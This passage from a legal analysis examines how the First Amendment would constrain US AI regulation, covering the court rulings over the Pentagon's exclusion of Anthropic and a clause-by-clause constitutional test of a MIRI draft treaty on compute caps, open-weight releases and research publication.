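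Lin quoted *Holder* against the government. Roberts had deferred to the executive in that case, but he also wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She contrasted Anthropic's case with a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an executive order despite some hostile remarks in a document issued with it. That order had a legitimate national security basis, and the appeals court believed the government would have issued it anyway. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, wrote in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* that the ruling in Anthropic's case illustrated the problems with "flimsy allegations" of security threats (Calvert, 2026).

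### The appeals court that disagreed

Lin's ruling may not last. The department had also excluded Claude from its systems under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. On September 25 that court upheld the exclusion 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reported that the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not to its speech.

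That distinction is reasonable in principle. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued in March that punishing a company for refusing to participate is not automatically punishing its speech, but it also treated the officials' attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric as near-admissions that its speech was part of the reason. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a narrower measure. An army may refuse to buy software whose maker limits its use, even if it may not order thousands of contractors to boycott that maker.

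The D.C. Circuit judges were also more reluctant to interfere. When they refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they compared the financial harm to one company with the risk of managing the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

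### Retaliation and general rules

Even if Lin's decision survives, it would give a court little guidance on a general limit on AI models, because a retaliation case is about why officials punished a particular speaker. Lin did not have to decide whether Claude's outputs were speech, because Anthropic's executives had criticised the government in interviews and essays. She also did not decide whether the measures discriminated against Anthropic because of its viewpoint.

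Someone challenging a general rule usually has to attack what the rule does. In *O'Brien*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban on destroying draft cards even though some members of Congress had wanted to punish protesters. If Congress banned every open-weight release above a capability threshold, a developer challenging the ban would have to show that it restricted speech and that the government's reasons were inadequate. Showing that a few senators disliked the company would probably not be enough.

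The two kinds of case can overlap when officials enforce a general rule selectively. Suppose five companies published equally capable models, and the government prosecuted only the one that had criticised the treaty. That company could bring a retaliation claim even if the rule itself was constitutional. An agency with wide discretion over licences would face more of these claims than one that decided by a published test score.

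### The record behind a treaty limit

In the earlier example, the researcher's model is above the threshold for a ban on open-weight releases of models that can break into networks without human help. To defend that ban, the government would need test results showing what such models can do and evidence that similar ones were not already available for download. Otherwise it would face much the same problem as in Anthropic's case, where it could not say what made Claude riskier than its competitors.

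Congress should make its findings before the ban takes effect and explain why milder measures, such as allowing only hosted access, would not work. In *TikTok*, the government could point to long negotiations over a security agreement that officials eventually rejected. In its papers on Anthropic, the department said only that less intrusive measures were unavailable. It did not discuss any, although the statute required an explanation.

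The government also needs evidence when it cites the treaty itself as a reason for the restriction. In *Holder*, Roberts was willing to infer how Turkey would react, but in *O Centro*, the case about sacramental tea, the Court wanted more than general statements. The two cases do not conflict directly, because a religious freedom statute governed *O Centro*, but a careful government would still get specific statements from its treaty partners and not rely on *Holder* alone.

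The government would also have to act consistently with its own warnings. In January 2025, three days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. The pause did not affect the case because the Court had already ruled. But if the government left a ban on AI model releases unenforced for a year, it would struggle to convince a judge that the next release was an emergency.

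The government should make as much of this evidence public as possible. The Supreme Court decided *TikTok* without relying on the classified material the government had filed, and Lin criticised the department for not showing Anthropic the basis for its decision in advance. Publishing some test results would show criminals how to carry out an attack, so the government could describe those results in general terms and let the judge and the researcher's lawyers examine the details under a protective order.

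A court might well uphold the ban on her weights on a record like this, especially if it applied intermediate scrutiny. The record would give much less support to a ban on her paper, because tests of a model do not show what readers of a paper will build, and *Holder* did not approve limits on independent speech.

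## A draft superintelligence treaty tested clause by clause

The United States would struggle to carry out a treaty that restricted the researcher's paper as strictly as her model weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that restricts computing, research and publication. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Scher also wrote the constitutional analysis with Mark.

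### What the draft would restrict

The drafters define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want governments to stop progress towards it until researchers know how to build it safely, which the drafters think might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. At first, those two countries would be the only members of an Executive Council overseeing a technical body that sets the detailed rules. Either could veto its decisions. The drafters concede that governments are not yet willing to do this.

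Articles II and IV limit training by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

- A run of up to 10^22 operations needs no report or approval.
- For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report all the code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors.
- A run above 10^24 is illegal, although the technical body may make exceptions for such things as medical technology and self-driving cars.

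Further training of an existing model has a lower cap of 10^23 operations. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps all these numbers. They are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone with more computing capacity than that would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

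Limits on training would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years.

Article VIII would also restrict research on training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each kind of research as "Controlled", which governments would have to monitor, or "Banned". The parties could not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

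Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the technical body could track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

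### What the drafters say about free speech

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary here. Their main American precedent is the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that applying it to private work is "a matter of unresolved constitutionality". A footnote explains that the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could consider the question.

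Some of the other precedents they cite support their case less than they suggest. These include the old encryption controls, which Bernstein and Junger challenged in court, and patent secrecy orders, which an inventor can avoid by not applying for a patent.

The drafters suggest that governments could begin by restricting the publication and funding of research, since most researchers obey the law and want to keep their jobs. That might well change researchers' behaviour, but American law treats the two very differently. Under *Rust v. Sullivan*, the government can largely choose which research to pay for, but a ban on publication is the hardest restriction to defend.

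The timetable in MIRI's summary would raise fewer constitutional problems. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips. They would then share information about their most capable systems and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits on research would come only with the full agreement.

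### Which obligations are most exposed

The table lists the obligations from easiest to hardest to defend in an American court. It includes a ban on open-weight release because Congress might add one, although none of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, specifically requires it.

| Obligation | Closest precedent | Likely test | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and capping training | *O'Brien*, which upheld the ban on destroying draft cards | Intermediate scrutiny at most | The government wins |
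| Reporting chips, code and data | *Zauderer* (1985), which let Ohio require factual statements in lawyers' advertising | Lenient for facts, much stricter for opinions | The government mostly wins |
| Limiting hosted access | *Lamont*, which protected Americans' right to receive foreign publications | Intermediate scrutiny for safeguards, strict scrutiny for forbidden topics | Safeguards survive, but a total ban might not |
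| Banning the conduct of research | No direct precedent; *O'Brien* by analogy | Intermediate scrutiny for computer experiments | Uncertain |
| Banning open-weight release | *Corley*, which upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs | Intermediate scrutiny, or strict scrutiny if Paradis is right | A narrow ban with good evidence probably survives |
| Banning publication of research | The Pentagon Papers case, which the newspapers won | Strict scrutiny and the presumption against prior restraints | The author usually wins |

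### Chips and training runs

Officials can count chips without reading what anyone has written. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and chips are an obvious chokepoint. The American rule of November 2026, for example, governs who may use chips remotely, regardless of what the user wants to say. If the government seized chips, their owners could demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, but that would not make the seizure a free speech case.

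A developer could object that limits on computing also limit expression. A newspaper might want to train a large model on its own archive, and the cap would prevent that just as a ban on the finished model would. The Supreme Court described the creation of information as speech in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), which struck down a Vermont law on the use of doctors' prescription records. The newspaper could also cite the decision striking down Minnesota's special tax on ink and paper.

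Salib answers this objection well in the Washington University Law Review, arguing that the First Amendment still applies, but less stringently, when the government regulates tools that people use for speech, such as loudspeakers. Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986) also supports the government. The Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where officials had found prostitution, because the law was not aimed at selling books. A cap on operations would likewise not be aimed at speech, since it would cover a protein-folding model as well as a chatbot. The newspaper could still train a smaller model or use an existing one.

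The exceptions to the cap are harder to defend. If the technical body let a hospital train a large medical model but refused the newspaper, it would be choosing between models by subject. The newspaper could then cite *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, which applied strict scrutiny to a sign code that treated signs differently by topic. A uniform cap would be safer in court, though it would block medical models that the drafters want to permit.

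Requiring developers to get permission between 10^22 and 10^24 operations is a more serious weakness. An American and a Chinese inspector could each read the newspaper's training data and refuse permission, and Article IV sets no deadline and doesn't limit their reasons. Even if a court considered this a content-neutral permit, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* requires adequate standards and effective judicial review. Congress could make an American agency issue every refusal on published technical grounds, which the developer could challenge in an American court, but China would have to accept that an American judge might overrule its inspector.

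### Reports and interviews

Owners of large chip clusters would have to tell the technical body where their chips are and how many they have, and update the information at least every 90 days. This requirement compels speech, but courts would probably accept it, as they accept the requirement to file tax returns.

How courts would rule on mandatory reports about models is harder to predict. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case for state laws that require AI companies to disclose information. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, says the outcome depends partly on whether a court treats the disclosure as commercial speech. If it does, the court must still choose between two tests. Under *Zauderer*, a factual disclosure usually needs only a reasonable connection to the government's purpose. Under *Central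 Hudson* (1980), the government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary.

An estimate of how much a model might help a terrorist is closer to an opinion than to a fact like the number of operations in a training run. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because the rule forced them to give opinions about that content. Keeping reports confidential would help companies protect trade secrets, but a court might still strike down the reporting requirement. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that charities tell California who their major donors were, even though the state did not intend to publish the names.

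Article IX also calls for a secure system for reporting restricted discoveries that researchers make by accident. If reporting were compulsory, a professor could argue that she sells nothing, so courts should not apply the lenient standard they use for laws regulating commercial speech.

Researchers could decline voluntary interviews. If Congress made the interviews compulsory, the government could cite Branzburg v. Hayes (1972), which required reporters to testify before grand juries. Researchers could still refuse to incriminate themselves. Unlike the November 2025 draft, the treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also monitor researchers' "whereabouts". Tracking people because of what they once studied would invite claims that the government was punishing them for their ideas.

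### Hosted access and open weights

The drafters want people to keep using existing AI systems, so their draft would let companies run old models on monitored chips. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If a model could, governments would need to control its use as well as its training.

Models have become much more capable since then, so a treaty signed now might need those extra controls. Measurements of power and network traffic can help inspectors tell training from ordinary use, but they are unlikely to show whether a user is asking for help with AI research or with chemistry homework. Someone would have to read the questions to find out. A rule against answering questions about machine learning would restrict speech by subject.

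Users would probably bring the strongest challenge, by claiming a right to receive the answers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) predicts that today's alarm about AI will later seem overblown, but a court could believe the government's evidence of danger. The court would probably uphold a requirement to block working attack code, but would be much more sceptical of a ban on all advice about training a neural network.

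By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and the weights of many were already available to download. The drafters do not think governments can stop people using these open-weight models, so they limit how much further training anyone may do on them, which avoids the dispute over whether weights are speech.

It also leaves a gap, because a company with a powerful private model could apparently publish the weights after the treaty took effect. Congress could ban such releases, but Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, writes that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The government would have more room if courts followed Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein in Lawfare, and less if they followed Paradis's view, also in Lawfare, that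 language models are pure speech.

### Doing research and writing about it

The First Amendment gives no one a general right to perform dangerous experiments. A government can forbid a virologist from altering a virus even though she hopes to learn something, and for the same reason it could probably forbid an AI experiment that uses thousands of chips.

But much AI research is harder to separate from thinking and writing. Someone can work out a better training algorithm in a notebook, and the drafters want the technical body to be able to restrict other approaches to AI that may need very little computing. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Supreme Court would not let a state punish a man for possessing obscene films at home, partly because the government may not control private thoughts. A ban on unpublished mathematics would look even harder to defend. Courts would be more likely to uphold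 a ban only on running experiments above a stated size.

The draft leaves some doubt about whether governments must ban private publication. Article VIII requires each government to prevent banned research by anyone in its territory. But the separate paragraph on teaching and publishing restricts the "Parties", which are governments. An American lawyer could read that paragraph as a promise that the government itself will not fund, teach or publish such work. Such a promise would raise few First Amendment problems.

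The drafters seem to intend a broader reading, because they write in their notes that the paragraph makes each state responsible for "prohibiting and preventing the individual activities". Adding a sentence that adopts the narrower reading would remove the worst constitutional conflict, but it would also let private researchers publish banned results they already had or explain results from abroad.

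### The researcher under an implementing act

Suppose Congress passes an act with four main provisions:

1. Nobody may exceed the treaty's training limits.
2. Nobody may publish the weights of a model that can break into a set share of test networks without human help.
3. Nobody may conduct research that the technical body has banned.
4. Nobody may publish or teach banned research, including training code, and authors in neighbouring fields must submit their drafts to an agency first.

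The researcher trained her model on eight H100 chips for two weeks. By the drafters' figures, that is slightly less than 10^22 operations, so she did not need permission for the run. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the training would have cost her about $8,000.

Her weights exceed the threshold in the second provision, and a court might well uphold the ban on releasing them if the evidence for it were strong enough. But the government could not easily argue that the treaty required the ban, because the treaty doesn't specifically mention releasing weights. The government would have to defend the ban with evidence about the model itself.

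Her training code is a closer case, even if a court accepts that it is speech. The government's case is strongest against the complete program, because a stranger could run it on rented chips without understanding it. If Congress defined the forbidden program by what it does, a court might uphold the ban, as the Second Circuit upheld the one in *Corley*. She would have a much stronger claim to publish a ten-line example in her paper that illustrates the method.

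The First Amendment should protect the paper itself. The requirement to submit drafts is a prior restraint that would fail Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. If Congress removed that requirement and punished authors only after publication, the ban would still face strict scrutiny. The government would have to explain why it had to restrict the paper as well as the weights and the finished program.

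A competent programmer could read the paper, write new code and train a similar model in two weeks for another $8,000. The researcher could therefore argue that the ban on her weights achieved very little. The government could answer that many criminals who can download the weights could not reproduce her work, and that even a short delay gives hospitals time to repair their systems.

Prosecutors might instead charge her under the third provision, for doing the research. They would probably learn of it from her paper, and Wisconsin v. Mitchell (1993) allows them to use someone's words as evidence of a crime. A ban on research could discourage publication without mentioning it. If officials prosecuted only researchers who published, she could argue that they were really punishing her for the paper.

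### A constitutional exception

The most direct solution is to write an exception into the treaty, as countries have done before. The 1988 United Nations convention on drug trafficking requires governments to criminalise public incitement to drug offences, but "subject to" each country's constitutional principles. Both the United States and China are parties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for surprise inspections, which the drafters also used as a precedent, are an even more useful model. A country may take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property when it decides how much access to allow. If it gives inspectors less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their concerns by other means.

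An AI treaty could work similarly. The United States would not have to ban papers that its Constitution protects, but in return it might stop funding the research, restrict government employees and contractors, and accept closer monitoring of its chips. Other governments would have more reason to accept this than the open-ended American reservation to the Genocide Convention, because they would get something in exchange and would know what the exception covered.

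China might still object that American researchers could improve AI methods while its own could not, although anyone in China could read the published papers, and a public paper is much easier to monitor than a secret project. China might instead ask for the same exception. Countries that joined mainly to stop dangerous methods from spreading would lose the most, since a paper posted in California is immediately available everywhere.

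If published research continued to cut computing needs to a third each year, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate. After four years, it would drop from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so some home computers would then exceed the limit. Progress would probably be slower under a treaty that also banned large experiments, but the drafters think monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

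This is also the government's best argument for restricting papers. The government could say that a narrow limit on publication now would prevent much more intrusive searches of people's homes later. A court might find that persuasive after other measures had failed, but it would be less likely to accept the argument in the treaty's first year, when it would rest on a prediction.

An exception would also protect the United States from accusations of cheating. Without one, another party could start the treaty's dispute process after an American court let someone publish, and the United States would have five days to respond to the inquiry.

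### Narrower definitions

The version of Article VIII on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts improvements to frontier training methods that would make AI more capable, or more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts training methods for consumer hardware and all research into AI not based on machine learning. The researcher's cheap training method would be hard to exclude from these categories.

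The November 2025 draft is narrower, restricting a training method only if it would "significantly" improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically" reduce its cost. The researcher could argue that her work is legal because finding software flaws is a specific application. But a model that understands software well may be better at other tasks too, and she couldn't know in advance whether the technical body would agree with her.

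Words like "dramatically" narrow the ban but also make it vaguer, which is a problem in a criminal law, especially one that affects speech. Congress could instead use a numerical threshold that a researcher could measure and a judge could understand, for example by covering only methods that cut the computing needed to reach a stated test score by a factor of ten.

The drawback is that people could stay below the threshold. If ten papers each saved 20%, the definition would cover none of them, however large their combined effect. A definition precise enough for an American court would miss much of the gradual progress that worries the drafters.

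The draft also lets the head of the technical body make immediate changes, lasting up to thirty days, to the boundaries of restricted research when waiting would create a security risk. Americans should not become criminals because an international official changed a definition overnight, so Congress could require an American agency to adopt and publish each change before anyone faced a penalty. Ordinary rulemaking can take many months, including a public comment period that often lasts 30 to 60 days. Rules that concern foreign affairs can sometimes skip the comment period, but even then a researcher would have time to publish before the new rule applied.

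### Licences with quick decisions

Congress might prefer to license weight releases case by case. Vagle advises including First Amendment protections in any such system. This is a sensible precaution, since adding a deadline and an appeal at the start is much easier than rebuilding the system after losing in court.

A licence for open-weight releases could follow *Freedman* closely. The agency would publish its tests, decide within, say, thirty days, and go to court itself if it wanted to stop a release. According to Mark, due process would also require the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

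The main drawback is that a mistake could be irreversible. If the agency missed its deadline and the law then allowed the release, nobody could recall the files. *Freedman* permits a brief hold while a court decides, so Congress could keep the weights offline for a short fixed period. That might be long enough to test hacking ability, but perhaps not to investigate a danger that takes months to assess. Vagle reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity, so the agency could also be busy.

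Other governments would also have to trust the system. An American judge could approve a release that the technical body considered dangerous, and the agency might lose the case because another country refused to let it use secret intelligence in court. A treaty could require the American agency to notify its partners before each hearing and give them a chance to submit evidence.

These procedures alone would not make a licence requirement for research papers constitutional. The Court designed the *Freedman* safeguards to help officials identify legally obscene films, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Because it does protect research papers, the government would still need an adequate reason to block one, even if its review were fast and fair.

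### Liability after publication

Congress could instead let people publish and hold them responsible for the consequences. This would avoid a prior restraint. The law could also require proof that the author intended to help someone commit a crime, as the federal law on bomb-making instructions does.

Liability without intent is much riskier. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* discusses the G.P. Putnam's Sons case, in which the Ninth Circuit refused in 1991 to make a publisher pay two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on its guidebook. The judges worried that such liability "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories". The researcher could make the same argument about her paper. The argument would be less helpful to a company whose hosted model gave someone dangerous instructions, because courts may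 treat the model as a product. One tracker already lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

Liability suits the treaty's purpose poorly because it comes after the damage. Fear of a lawsuit might make a large company more careful, but a graduate student could not pay for a hospital's losses. Other governments would also find the commitment weak, since an American could publish first and face a jury years later. Damages also could not remedy human extinction, which the drafters want to prevent.
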